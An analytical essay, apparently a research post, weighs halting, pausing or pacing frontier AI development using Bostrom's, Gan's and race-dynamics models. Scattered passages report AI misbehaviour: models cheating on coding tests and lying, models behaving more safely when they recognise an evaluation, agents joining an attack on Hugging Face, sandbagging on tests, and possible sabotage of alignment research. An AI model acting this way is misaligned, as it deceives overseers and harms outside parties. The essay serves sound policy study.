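The plan implies a very long halt. In the discussion under MIRI's update, one commenter thought embryo selection would take decades to generations and that gene editing for intelligence was not feasible in the next few decades. Another replied that known genetic variants could already raise an embryo's IQ by about 30 points. Even if the second commenter is right, the child would have to grow up and learn the field, so the halt would have to last at least a generation unless researchers found a way to enhance adults. Barnett and Scher allow for a halt of years, decades or centuries.

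A halt of that length also has to be strict. Yudkowsky argues that if the big developers merely refrain from building dangerous systems, they postpone the deadline, because hardware will spread and algorithms will improve until weaker actors can build such systems. In his view, removing the deadline requires stopping both hardware and software progress worldwide. Barnett and Scher also expect better algorithms to make existing hardware more dangerous if present trends continue, but they note that ideas may become harder to find.

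It is also unclear who would decide when to end the halt. Barnett and Scher would lift it once humanity had justified confidence that development would not cause catastrophe. But if present researchers cannot tell a real solution from a false one, governments advised by them will struggle to know when their confidence is justified. MIRI recognises this problem and mentions clearer criteria for success as an advantage of enhancing humans instead. Those criteria would help regulators judge whether the enhancement had worked, but somebody would still have to decide whether to trust the enhanced researchers when they announced a solution.

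### Would a long halt be worth it?

Many people now alive would die before such a halt ended, and Bostrom weighs those deaths against the gain in safety. His model assumes that 1 in 40 people die each year before launch and 1 in 1,400 after a successful launch. Under these rates, the best length of delay depends on the starting risk and on how fast safety work lowers it.

The table gives Bostrom's results for starting risks above and below 80 percent, with all years of life counted equally. The last column applies his rule for when another year of waiting stops being worthwhile.

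| Safety progress per year | Best delay from 20% risk | Best delay from 50% | Best delay from 99% | Risk at which waiting stops paying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | launch at once | launch at once | never launch | – |
| 0.1% | launch at once | launch at once | 58.1 years | 93% |
| 1% | launch at once | launch at once | 35.5 years | 69% |
| 10% | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 15.9 years | 19% |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.9 years | 3% |
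| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2.0 years | 1% |
| 99% | 9.5 months | 11.9 months | 1.1 years | 0.5% |

If the starting risk is 50 percent, an early launch is best when progress is either very fast or very slow. Fast progress soon lowers the risk enough that a long wait is unnecessary, while with very slow progress people die waiting for little added safety. The best delay is longest at an intermediate rate of 10 percent a year. If the starting risk is 99 percent, slower progress means a longer delay, and with no progress at all the best choice is never to launch. The belief that research barely advances is therefore a reason to launch at once if the starting risk is 50 percent, but to wait two generations if it is 99 percent.

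The longest of these delays, with progress of 0.1 percent a year, still ends in a launch with a 93 percent chance of killing everyone, so it is not the halt MIRI wants. In the model, that launch is still a good bet for people now alive because the risk is below Bostrom's 97 percent threshold.

A constant rate of progress also fits slow research better than intractable research, where little happens until better-equipped people arrive. If the risk instead stays at 80 percent for 30 years and then halves every year, with Bostrom's death rates unchanged, waiting about 35 years to launch gives people now alive an average of about 590 more years, although more than half of them die before the launch. Launching today gives them 280. If the effort to enhance people might fail and leave the risk at 80 percent after 30 years, waiting breaks even with launching today at about a 29 percent chance of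 success. If the risk starts at 50 percent, however, launching today gives an average of 700 years, and waiting is worse even if the enhancement is certain to work.

These answers also depend on how people value the years they might gain. Discounting future years by 3 percent a year lengthens the 58-year delay in the table to 825 years, so nobody alive now would see the launch. With no safety progress, the same discounting rules out a launch at a risk of 50 percent as well as at 80 percent. If life after a successful launch is also twice as good as life now, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* again favours launching at once at 50 percent, but not at 80 percent.

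All of this counts only people now alive. Those who also count future generations reply that the model leaves out almost everyone whose life is at stake. Bostrom leaves that analysis for later work, but notes that he showed in 2003 that even very long delays can in theory be best from this wider viewpoint if they lower existential risk. He also points to Binder's model, in which waiting is worthwhile as long as the yearly percentage increase in the chance of a successful launch from safety work is greater than the yearly risk of extinction from everything else. Suppose the starting risk is 99 percent, safety work removes 1 percent of the remaining risk each year, and the other extinction risks total 0.1 percent a year. The best delay is then about 240 years, by which time the launch risk has fallen to 9 percent. When Bostrom counted only people now alive, the best delay was 35.5 years, with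 a launch risk of 69 percent.

Counting future generations does not automatically favour a permanent ban, though. If other dangers continue to pose a 0.1 percent risk of extinction every year, one of them will eventually destroy humanity. Someone who thinks alignment is impossible and wants never to build superintelligence therefore also needs humanity to reduce those other risks without it.

### If the pessimists are wrong

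A person can have a high estimate of catastrophe on the present course and still think safety research is tractable and worth funding. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* quotes the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt as saying that risk seems "very elastic to how much people try". He has written that political will for international coordination and significant investment in safety work could reduce existential risk from misalignment to 7 percent. That figure assumes coordination as well as research, so it is not an estimate of what research could do alone.

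How much extra money would help depends on whether a solution to alignment is slow to reach or out of reach. *What would we do if alignment were futile?*, which its author no longer endorses, includes a guess that progress rises with the square root of spending. Raising spending from $100 million to $2 billion a year would then fit 22 years of progress into five. That is a large gain if research is just slow, but if λ is 0.001, the same increase only raises the yearly chance of a solution from 0.1% to less than 0.5%.

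The evidence that alignment is out of reach is weaker than MIRI's confidence suggests. One commenter on its strategy update estimated that only 10 to 20 people had ever developed original approaches to the problem, many of them with similar assumptions. Physicists who shared a mistaken idea of absolute rest spent decades looking for the ether, until Einstein dropped that idea and made rapid progress. Before MIRI changed its strategy, Soares wrote in *A central AI alignment problem* that it was "flatly false" that he was pessimistic because the technical problem was extraordinarily hard. A big reason for his pessimism was that almost nobody worked on the parts he considered central, which is a reason to redirect research before giving up on it. By the time of the strategy update, however, he and Yudkowsky both believed that humanity should not attempt technical alignment at its current level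 of cognitive ability.

Another forum post, *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, accepts that an AI takeover is plausible but argues that Yudkowsky's arguments do not justify putting its probability above 98 percent. In Bostrom's model, that disagreement can determine whether to launch. If there is no safety progress, the best choice for people now alive is never to launch if the risk is 99 percent, but to launch immediately if it is 95 percent.

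Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) plans for several levels of alignment difficulty instead of assuming one. In optimistic scenarios, existing techniques are largely sufficient, and Anthropic would expect its alignment work mainly to speed up beneficial uses. In intermediate scenarios, catastrophe is possible but a substantial scientific effort can prevent it, and the company would look for safe ways of training powerful systems and share those methods. In pessimistic scenarios, safety is essentially unsolvable. Anthropic says it would gather evidence of this and raise the alarm, so that the world's institutions could prevent anyone from building dangerous systems. If the problem were only nearly unsolvable, the response could instead be to direct collective effort into safety research and halt AI progress in the meantime.

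Anthropic, a leading developer, accepts on paper that intractable alignment would be a reason to stop. It disagrees with MIRI about which scenario is real and how anyone would find out. Anthropic warns that the most pessimistic scenarios might look like optimistic ones until very powerful systems exist, and that it should act as though it may be in a pessimistic scenario unless it has sufficient evidence otherwise. It also says that safety research needs frontier models. Building them to study them makes sense if alignment is moderately hard, but brings the danger closer if alignment is nearly impossible. If Yudkowsky is right that alignment gets only one critical try, the clearest evidence for the pessimistic scenario would arrive too late to act on.

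Anthropic's 2025 essay *Putting up Bumpers* describes a way to find out by trial and error whether alignment is tractable. Developers would train a system, test it with many largely independent methods, look for the cause of any sign of misalignment, and go back and retrain. If they kept failing in consistent ways, they would change plans and explain why alignment did not seem tractable. Each round favours models that happen to evade the tests. The essay suggests that a full set of excellent tests could survive thousands of rounds, while two or three tests could fail within a few rounds.

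In support, the essay reports essentially no naturally occurring case of misalignment that thorough testing clearly could not have caught. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because nobody would yet know about a case that every test had missed. The essay also limits the claim to early systems at about the level of human experts, and predicts that its main assumptions will start to fail once AI reasons much better than people.

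Researchers who have studied recent models closely tend to find them better behaved than the most pessimistic arguments suggest. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic wrote in late 2025, in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, that most current language models are pretty well aligned. Jan Leike, also of Anthropic, argued in January 2026, in *Alignment is not solved*, that the problem increasingly looks solvable, even though some early models trained heavily with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful results, had cheated on coding tests or lied a lot. Both researchers still consider alignment unsolved.

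Other findings make good behaviour harder to interpret. Großmann cites an experiment by Deckenbach and colleagues (2026), who trained models further on texts describing evaluation procedures. The models then refused harmful requests more often on safety benchmarks, which suggests that models can look safer than they are when they recognise a test. Großmann also cites an investigation by the evaluation group METR into an attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI company Hugging Face. The agents recognised that nobody had intended the attack and took part anyway.

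It is also unclear whether alignment gets harder as models grow. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) gathers mixed findings from earlier work. Larger models flattered users more and were easier to corrupt with poisoned training data, but human feedback improved large models while making small ones less capable. In one set of models, size was unrelated to how well they resisted attempts to bypass their safeguards. The paper proposes measuring each risk separately, and its own first measurements do not show whether the overall problem is getting harder for frontier systems.

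Anthropic hopes that earlier AI systems, aligned by trial and error, will do much of the research needed to align systems beyond the human level. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that an AI able to solve problems that defeat the best human researchers would already be dangerous, and that nobody could check its proposals. They may be right about the hardest parts of the problem, but there may also be a range in which AI can do useful alignment work while people can still catch its mistakes. In that case, research that is out of reach today could become slow but feasible, or even fast, which would strengthen the case for halting later.

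## Do short timelines favour stopping?

If alignment is solvable but time is short, delay seems like the natural remedy because it gives researchers more time. In the little-time case of the four-case model, one extra year of research lowered the risk from 80 percent to 64 percent, and five extra years lowered it to 26 percent. Those figures assume that the halt begins before anyone builds superintelligence, which is hardest to guarantee when little time remains. They also assume that researchers use the time well and that development does not speed up afterwards to make up for the delay.

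Current forecasts leave little time. In January 2026 Amodei expected AI as capable as all humans within two years, according to Fortune (2026), which noted that he had been better at predicting AI's capabilities than its effects. The AI Futures Project's dates have moved closer during the year. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median date for an Automated Coder had moved from late 2029 to mid 2028 in three months. An AI company with an Automated Coder would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work. The next forecasts concern a Superhuman AI Researcher, which would make a company prefer relying on automated researchers alone to relying on the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, the group member with the shortest timelines, gave this milestone only an even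 chance of arriving before 2029. By November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expected it in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development, as they reported in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*.

### One person's research against everyone's delay

In November 2022, Larsen, Wasil and Jimenez argued in a forum post that about half of alignment researchers should try to buy time instead of working on alignment directly. Their examples included explaining the dangers to AI companies, arranging meetings between rival laboratories, and designing tests that would persuade a company to hold back a dangerous model. They expected human-level AI in 5 to 15 years and thought current approaches to alignment were unlikely to work.

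A reader called Emrik turned their main argument into an inequality. A researcher with n years left before dangerous AI arrives can contribute n years of research. If the same person instead delays AI by m years, and p researchers can all use the delay, the contribution is m × p years. Delay wins when

m × p > n.

With 300 researchers and ten years left, one person would need to achieve a delay of only 12 days. With two years left, two and a half days would be enough. The inequality therefore seems to favour delay more as timelines shorten.

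But it treats all researchers as equal. Larsen and colleagues thought that the best might be 50 to 100 times as valuable as the median. This gives a median researcher good reason to buy time, since the best researchers get to use it too, but it also gives the best a reason to carry on with research. Someone as valuable as 50 average researchers, with ten years left, would have to delay AI by 20 months to make up for the lost research.

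A bigger difficulty is that the inequality credits one person with the whole delay. Another reader, Linch, commented on *Instead of technical research, more people should focus on buying time* (Akash, 2022), a copy of the post on a second forum. Linch guessed that there were about 300 alignment researchers and 30,000 people making AI more capable, so that buying time would be about 100 times less efficient on average. To see why, suppose one person's campaigning cancels the work of k of the q people advancing AI, for all n remaining years. The delay is then roughly m = kn/q, and putting this into Emrik's inequality gives

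k > q / p.

With Linch's figures, k must exceed 100. This threshold does not depend on the number of years left, because a person with less time to do research also has less time to campaign. Short timelines favour delay only if the delay a person can win does not shrink along with the time left. That might be true of delay won through a law that takes effect soon, but it would not be true of delay that takes years of persuasion to win.

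Emrik's inequality also assumes that time is the bottleneck, so every year of a researcher's work is worth the same. Emrik later pointed out that a good idea found now can spread through the field and make everyone more productive, so early research is worth more than the same amount done later. Another commenter thought it would be fairly easy to double such a small field, and much harder to hold back many companies with strong reasons to continue. In the four-case formula, doubling research productivity lowers the risk exactly as much as doubling the time left.

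Efforts to delay AI can even speed it up. A commenter, habryka, who was considering such work himself, expected most of these efforts to make things worse, because he thought telling people how powerful AI will be mostly makes them want to help build it. The post's own rough calculation also gave a modest return of 1.5 to 5 quality-adjusted hours of research for each hour a researcher spent on buying time.

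Larsen and colleagues said that most of their estimated chance of doom came from not having a solution to alignment, so they would accept a somewhat lower chance that developers used a solution in return for a higher chance of finding one. Someone whose estimate is high because they expect developers to ignore a solution should refuse that trade.

### How long a delay has to be

Years of research do not guarantee safety. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan asks how much protection the research must produce and whether there is time to produce it. He imagines a government making two promises. The first is a ceiling on the monthly hazard of catastrophe. The second is a deadline, under which each level of capability must arrive no more than 12 months later than it would have at full speed, because a rival might have caught up by then.

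Gan divides the danger into state hazard and step hazard. State hazard comes from keeping an existing model in use, and it builds up month by month. Step hazard comes from moving to a stronger model that nobody yet understands, and it builds up with each gain in capability, however long the gain takes. Spreading the same gains over more months therefore adds state hazard and leaves the total step hazard unchanged. In this accounting, protection comes from safety research rather than from slowness itself, because the research lowers both kinds of hazard for every later model.

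In Gan's scenario, the argument then runs as follows.

1. Without any safety research, the strongest model would carry a state hazard of 2.82 a month. (A hazard is a rate, so it can exceed one.) The ceiling is 0.0492 a month for three companies together, or about 1.6 percent each. Research must therefore cut the hazard about 57-fold.
2. Halving the hazard 5.8 times cuts it 57-fold.
3. A company that puts all its computing power into safety research needs 2.9 months for each halving, so 5.8 halvings take at least 17.2 months.
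4. Development takes 18 months at full speed and may take 12 more, which makes 30 months. Research at the scenario's rate fits into that period. If research is less than 17.2/30, or 0.57, times as productive as Gan assumes, no policy can keep both promises.

The figure of 0.57 is generous because it leaves no computing power for building anything. Gan therefore also tests a policy he calls learn-then-replay, in which the company does only safety research for the first 12 months, then follows the original full-speed schedule a year late. Computing power doubles every six months in the scenario, so after a year the company can keep to that schedule with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and it puts the rest into safety. Advancing at full pace adds step hazard equal to the state hazard, so the final model needs one more halving. The policy works if research is at least 0.69 times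 as productive as assumed. At exactly 0.69, it leaves an 8 percent chance of catastrophe, against 75 percent at full speed in the original scenario. Between 0.57 and 0.69, Gan's results do not show whether any policy would work.

This leaves customers with no service for 30 months, though over five years they lose only 13 percent of the service's value. If regulators could be sure that research was as productive as Gan assumes, 7.5 months of learning would be enough, and customers would lose about 4 percent.

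These are scenario values, not measurements. Gan chose the productivity of safety research so that a 12-month pause would cut the risk from 75 percent to 40 percent, the AI Futures Project's guess for a well-regulated slowdown. His scenario is therefore not evidence that a year of delay would reduce risk that much, but it does show how strongly the required delay depends on the assumed productivity. At half that productivity, staying under the ceiling takes 25 months of delay, and at a quarter it takes 52, far more than the deadline allows. If half of what researchers learn from early models stops applying to later ones, learn-then-replay requires research to be more productive than Gan assumes.

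The starting risk matters much less. Gan reran the scenario with full-speed risks of 25, 10 and 5 percent, lowering the ceiling in proportion, and the required productivity did not change. So two people who disagree widely about p(doom) can agree on how long a pause must last to cut the risk by a given fraction, if they agree on how fast safety research works.

A monthly ceiling on the hazard also limits total risk less than it seems to. If the hazard stayed at the ceiling of 0.0492 for all 30 months, the chance of catastrophe would be 77 percent, slightly worse than at full speed. Learn-then-replay does far better because it keeps the hazard well below the ceiling for most of that time.

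### Amodei's extra year or two

Amodei's case for slowing down in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) also depends on what researchers could do with the time. He writes that a pause made little sense when people proposed one in 2023, because the models of the time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. Studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He considers current models an almost endless source of insight. If slowing down gave developers even one or two more years before models reach critical capabilities, and they used that time for alignment, he thinks they could greatly reduce the risk.

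Two developments changed Amodei's mind about speed. The first is that AI has advanced much faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because it increasingly helps to build its successors. The second is the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. Amodei thinks a more capable group of agents, no better aligned, could have done catastrophic damage. He worries that within 6 to 12 months such a group might be able to take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers.

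Whether a year or two is enough depends on researchers' chance of success each year, which is also the unknown in Gan's scenario. In the little-time case, where that chance is 20 percent, two extra years lower the risk to 51 percent. To halve the risk in a single year, researchers would need a 50 percent chance. Amodei argues that today's models have made safety research far more productive than it was a few years ago. Gan accepts this as a reason for optimism, but notes that it doesn't give regulators a number they can rely on.

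Amodei wants companies to slow down without stopping. His plan begins with placing outside evaluators in each frontier company with employee-like access, a step Anthropic has committed to taking on its own. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and their governments would seek agreement with authoritarian ones. In November, Amodei added speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors without effective restraint. He still called stopping or pausing infeasible and undesirable, partly because he believes people can build AI safely. He said Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. So short timelines lead him to favour slowing down, though he would see a reason to stop if alignment looked intractable.

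Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that a commercial race makes the dangers worse, but objects to letting the industry police itself. He points out that Anthropic is currently winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. His objection concerns who would control the pace, so it doesn't weaken the argument for slowing down.

### A halt that comes too late

A halt also takes time to arrange. In June 2026, Amodei called the machinery of policy "slow and rickety" and worried that governments' early actions were at least a year behind AI's progress. International agreements usually take longer than domestic rules, because more governments have to accept the terms and find ways to check on one another.

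Lifland and colleagues think the US government could impose a domestic pause today with very little preparation. It would provide at most about a year of extra time before China caught up, unless China also slowed down. An international agreement could provide years or even decades, but would take longer to set up. Without preparation, it might also require blunter measures, such as each country temporarily shutting down most of its AI chips.

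A small extension of the little-time case shows the effect this difference can have. Suppose that superintelligence is equally likely to arrive at any moment in the next two years, leaving one year on average, that research productivity is still 0.223 a year, and that every halt succeeds if it begins in time. The risk is then 81 percent. The table shows how far each action would lower it, using invented set-up times.

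| Action | Time to arrange | Fall in risk |
|---|---|---|
| Research productivity doubled at once | none | 15 points |
| One-year domestic pause | 3 months | 14 points |
| Five-year international halt | 18 months | 11 points |
| Five-year international halt, prepared in advance | 3 months | 46 points |

The five-year halt ranks last in the table if nobody has prepared for it, because superintelligence arrives first in three cases out of four. If governments have already prepared, the halt is worth about three times as much as anything else in the table. Very short timelines can therefore weaken the case for campaigning for a treaty from scratch and strengthen the case for a quick domestic pause that leaves time to negotiate one. People who expect longer timelines have more reason to start preparing a treaty now, because the preparation would probably finish in time.

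### Pausing now or waiting for a signal

An early pause starts immediately, whatever current systems can do, while a conditional pause starts when tests show that a system has reached a dangerous threshold, such as being able to copy itself to other computers and keep running there. The conditional pause ends when the developer can show that the danger is under control.

The main argument for waiting is that researchers can study more powerful models, which may resemble the dangerous ones more closely. Larsen and colleagues made this argument in 2022, writing that a year gained near the end would go to a larger field of researchers who understood the problem better and knew which designs they had to make safe. A conditional pause may also be easier to agree on, because nobody has to give up anything they are doing now and support for stopping is likely to grow once people can see a dangerous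 result.

Tying a pause to a capability test instead of a calendar date also makes its timing less dependent on uncertain forecasts. The AI Futures Project's forecasters can move a median by more than a year within one quarter, so a pause set for a particular date could easily start at the wrong time. With a test, the pause would start when the capability appeared, provided the test worked.

But the test may give its signal too late. Lifland and colleagues are confident that aggressive pacing would be good from roughly the Automated Coder onwards, but disagree about starting now. They warn that governments might change their minds before then, or might not agree that the milestone has passed until AI has reached more dangerous ones. Companies could also make their models underperform on the tests, although the group thinks auditors could probably catch this. The whole group wants moderate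 pilots immediately, so that regulators learn how to impose a stricter regime before they need one.

Gan's scenario illustrates how exact the timing might have to be. In the version that favours waiting, research productivity triples and half of the early knowledge goes out of date. With the original hazard ceiling of 0.0492 a month, a 12-month pause fails no matter when it starts. With a ceiling about three times as high, it works only if it starts between months 13.5 and 15.8 of the 18-month takeoff. An earlier pause produces knowledge too weak to protect the final models, and by the time a later one starts, the hazard has already exceeded the ceiling. Governments would have a little over two months to notice the signal, agree on what it meant and stop the companies. Doubling the higher ceiling opens the window from month 8.5, but means accepting a hazard of 0.30 a month, or about a 26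 percent chance of catastrophe in a single month.

Amodei's objection to the 2023 proposals is much weaker against a pause now, since he says himself that current models already offer plenty to study. If today's models still offered little to learn from, a conditional pause would be the better choice.

### When development resumes

A pause may delay dangerous AI by less time than the pause lasts. If companies keep buying chips while they are forbidden to train stronger models, they will have far more computing power when the pause ends. This is known as a compute overhang.

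In the scenario Gan models, computing power quadruples during a 12-month pause, which doubles the speed of capability research if companies return to their usual habits. Takeoff then lasts about 11 months instead of 18, so the final milestone arrives only about 5 months late. A two-year pause delays the milestone by about a year and shortens takeoff to six and a half months.

Faster development after a pause may also be more dangerous. Gan assumes that a given advance carries the same step hazard at any speed. That could easily be wrong if people need time between models to discover what has gone wrong. For example, Anthropic's plan is to test, find the cause of any problem and retrain, and each stage takes time.

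The overhang is a good argument against a pause that simply expires, but a weaker one against pausing at all, because a government can also restrict development after the pause. Learn-then-replay does this by limiting capability research to an eighth of a company's computing power when development resumes. Lifland and colleagues worry more about an international agreement that collapses, since nobody may then be able to enforce a gradual restart. Their Plan A includes "mutually assured compute destruction" to prevent accumulated chips from enabling a very fast takeoff.

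### Could AI supply the missing time?

Short timelines would matter less if AI could do alignment research quickly. Larsen and colleagues thought in 2022 that a year of research with capable AI assistants might plausibly be worth 5 to 10 times as much as a year without them, provided the assistants helped alignment research more than capability research.

The four-case formula shows why the condition matters. If AI makes capability research a times as fast, the remaining time falls from T to T/a. If it makes alignment research b times as productive, λ becomes bλ. The risk then depends on

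λT × (b / a).

In the little-time case, the risk stays at 80 percent if AI doubles the speed of both capability and alignment research. It rises to 89 percent if AI doubles only the speed of capability research, and falls to 57 percent if AI makes capability research twice as fast and alignment research five times as fast. To reduce risk as much as a five-year halt, AI would have to speed up alignment research six times as much as capability research.

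The best current estimate concerns AI progress in general. According to the November update by Lifland and colleagues, the evaluation group METR estimates that Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the acceleration. This shows that AI can speed up research a good deal, but not that b is larger than a. The forecasters treated it as a reason to expect dangerous AI sooner. Gan notes that nobody has measured how much hazard a given amount of safety research removes.

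AI can help with some safety work. Gan used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra in his paper and to write its simulation code, then checked all the output himself. A person can tell whether the answers to problems like these are right. Much alignment research is harder to judge, because a method that makes a model look safe on every available test may still fail in a more capable one. Capability researchers usually have a clearer measure of success, such as whether a new model scores higher or costs less to train, so their work may be easier to automate. A misaligned model might also sabotage the research, or align its successor to itself instead of to its developers.

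More computing power cannot fully replace time, either. Gan assumes that a company that raises safety research from 5 to 100 percent of its computing use learns only 2.74 times as fast, because part of what it learns comes from watching models in use and extra computing power brings diminishing returns on the rest. Some research also has to happen in sequence, because one experiment depends on the result of another. AI can shorten each step, but running a thousand copies of a model does not make a series of ten such experiments a thousand times as fast. Larsen and colleagues mention the view that this serial work could be the real bottleneck.

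Automated alignment research may therefore be more useful alongside a pause than in place of one. During a pause on stronger models, existing models could keep working on alignment without bringing the deadline closer. Regulators would have to stop companies from using this work as cover for capability research. Lifland and colleagues suggest making companies publish the code and results of their required safety research, so that competitors would benefit from any capability research done under that label. The required share of computing power would start at about 5 percent and rise to perhaps 25 percent once the rule worked. In the little-time case, a one-year pause combined with doubled alignment productivity would lower the risk to 41 percent, compared with 64 percent for either alone.

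## What follows if the danger comes from a race between developers?

In the not-adopted case of the four-case model, all the danger came from developers not using a known solution. A race is one reason they might not use it. When a company spends an extra month on safety, it alone loses customers and perhaps its leadership of the industry. But it gets only part of the benefit, because reducing the risk of a catastrophe protects everyone, and its rivals can still cause one. Each company may therefore take less care than it would if they all decided together.

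### Why each team cuts safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) presents a simple model in which several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. The winner's AI then causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between teams.

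Take two teams that know each other's capabilities, and let Δ be the leader's advantage. If the leader chooses safety s, the other team can overtake it by choosing just under s − Δ, which is worth about s − Δ to that team. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. The trailing team therefore holds back only if

s ≤ Δ / e.

If the leader were any safer than that, it would risk losing the race. With an advantage of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, it chooses s = 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60 percent. If both teams had chosen complete safety, the leader would have won without any danger, and its expected payoff would have been 1 instead of 0.4. The trailing team's would have been 0.5 instead of 0.2. Neither team can bring about that outcome alone, though both would prefer it.

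More enmity between teams makes the race more dangerous, and adding teams usually does too. The danger falls as μ rises, because the outcome then depends more on skill and less on recklessness. Information can also increase the risk. With μ = 1 and complete enmity, two teams that don't know anyone's capability, including their own, both choose a safety level of s = 0.5, which gives a 50 percent risk. If they know both capabilities, the average risk rises to 67 percent, because teams that find themselves nearly level cut safety almost to nothing. With five teams, the risk is 80 percent without that knowledge and 83 percent with it.

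### When better safety methods help

Alignment research can help a great deal in such a race if it reduces the speed developers lose by being safe. Suppose a new method halves that loss at every level of safety in the two-team example. The trailing team must then give up twice as much safety to overtake, so the leader can choose s = 0.8 without being overtaken, and the risk falls from 60 percent to 20 percent.

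Now suppose the new method instead prevents one disaster in ten, however careless the winner is. If nobody changed their behaviour, the risk would fall from 60 to 54 percent. But winning recklessly is now less dangerous, so the trailing team is more willing to try it. The leader has to cut its own safety to about 0.29 to stay ahead, and the risk rises to 64 percent, leaving everyone worse off even though the method works as intended.

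Economists call this kind of response risk compensation. Drivers with better brakes, for instance, may drive faster. In *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe study it among states racing for a dangerous technology, where competitors can cancel the gain from better safety methods by racing faster. They may also cancel only part of it. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan models a 25 percent increase in the productivity of safety research, which would lower the risk from 75 percent to 63 percent if companies kept to their old pace. Because they speed up, the risk falls only to 66 percent. Across the improvements he tests, faster racing cancels between 26 and 34 percent of the gain.

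Forcing companies to do more safety research has a similar result. If every company must spend 25 percent of its computing power on safety instead of 5 percent, racing companies raise the share they spend on capability research from 50 percent to 75 percent by taking computing power away from customers. The risk still falls, to about 54 percent. A rule that also limited the companies' speed would reduce it to about 4 percent.

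A person who blames the race can therefore still support alignment research, but has reason to be selective about which kind. The most useful methods take developers little time, since a company can adopt them without falling behind. Safeguards that make haste less dangerous are more useful where something else already limits the pace of development.

### How much of the danger comes from racing?

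Gan's model has three identical companies, each of which chooses how much computing power to put into capability research. A catastrophe at any one of them destroys the value of all three. If there is no catastrophe, they compete for a commercial prize worth half the industry's value, and a one-year head start multiplies a company's odds of winning it against a rival by 2.5.

Let V be the cumulative hazard that one more month of delay removes. A racing company accepts the month only if

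V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

Here N is the number of companies, r is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how strongly the prize depends on arriving early, and π is the prize's share of the industry's value. With N = 3, r = 0.25 percent, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, a company will slow down only if each month of delay removes at least about 0.083 of cumulative hazard. If one rule bound all three companies, they would accept any month of delay that removed at least r, or 0.0025, because they would count the whole danger and none would lose ground to the others.

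| Arrangement | Computing power for capability research | Length of takeoff | Catastrophe probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four companies racing | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three companies racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Two companies racing | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Three companies, prize independent of speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
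| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 5.8% |

The common rule lowers the risk by 69 percentage points. If the risk at full speed is only 25 percent, the reduction shrinks to 21 points. The rule is also close to a halt, since it leaves less than a thousandth of computing power for capability research and stretches takeoff to nearly six years. A rule that may add only a year leaves the risk near one half. So, at least in this scenario, removing the danger takes a long slowdown even if most of it comes from racing.

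Gan attributes most of the gap to the contest for the prize. If speed no longer affected who won, the risk would fall to 12 percent, which closes 91 percent of the gap. But the contest's share depends on which cause is removed first. If each company instead had to count in full the danger its own research adds, as very strict liability might require, the risk would fall to 33 percent even with the contest in place. The contest would then explain only 39 percent of the gap. Gan also assumed a strong contest by choosing κ so that three racing companies would spend exactly half their computing power on capability research.

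The common rule maximises the companies' joint value. It leaves out the loss to everyone else from a catastrophe, which would favour more caution, and the loss to customers from slower progress, which would favour less.

The race also cannot fully explain a high estimate. If safety research were useless, a slower pace would only add danger in Gan's model, and companies would not slow down whether they were racing or following a common rule. Ending the race lowers the risk so much because Gan assumes researchers use the extra time well.

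A voluntary promise to keep to the common pace would not hold, because each company would gain by breaking it. If only one company slows down, its rivals slow down less than it does. Gan applies the same reasoning to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed in September 2026. The accord provides for safety controls and audits but doesn't limit speed, so each company still gains as much as before from going faster.

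Companies could reach the common pace without limits on anyone if they all published each capability finding immediately. Nobody could then get ahead, and each company would have to take into account all the danger its research created. In practice, companies publish late and keep some work private, and foreign rivals read what they publish. Gan's model leaves out foreign rivals, although they are the usual reason to doubt that a domestic rule can last 69 months.

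### Pausing with a rival abroad

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a race between countries instead of companies. The follower starts six months behind and advances partly through its own research and partly by absorbing the leader's discoveries. The leader's discoveries supply 81 percent of the follower's progress at the start, but this contribution shrinks as the gap closes. If the leader pauses alone, the follower therefore needs 12 months to catch up, not six.

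That gives a leading country only a little room to stop by itself. Two milder restraints, a ceiling on monthly hazard and a rule that makes companies do research with older models, lower the leader's own risk but raise the world's if the follower keeps racing. Both slow the leader mostly near the end of takeoff, which lets the follower catch up when its systems are already very capable. Gan finds that requiring companies to reserve computing power for other uses spreads the delay more evenly.

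Both countries can do better with a monitored agreement to pause capability research while safety research continues, but each has a reason to continue capability research in secret. The agreement can hold if each country gains at least as much from cooperating as it gives up for the monitoring needed to deter cheating, and if a country that detects cheating still has time to restart its own research and respond.

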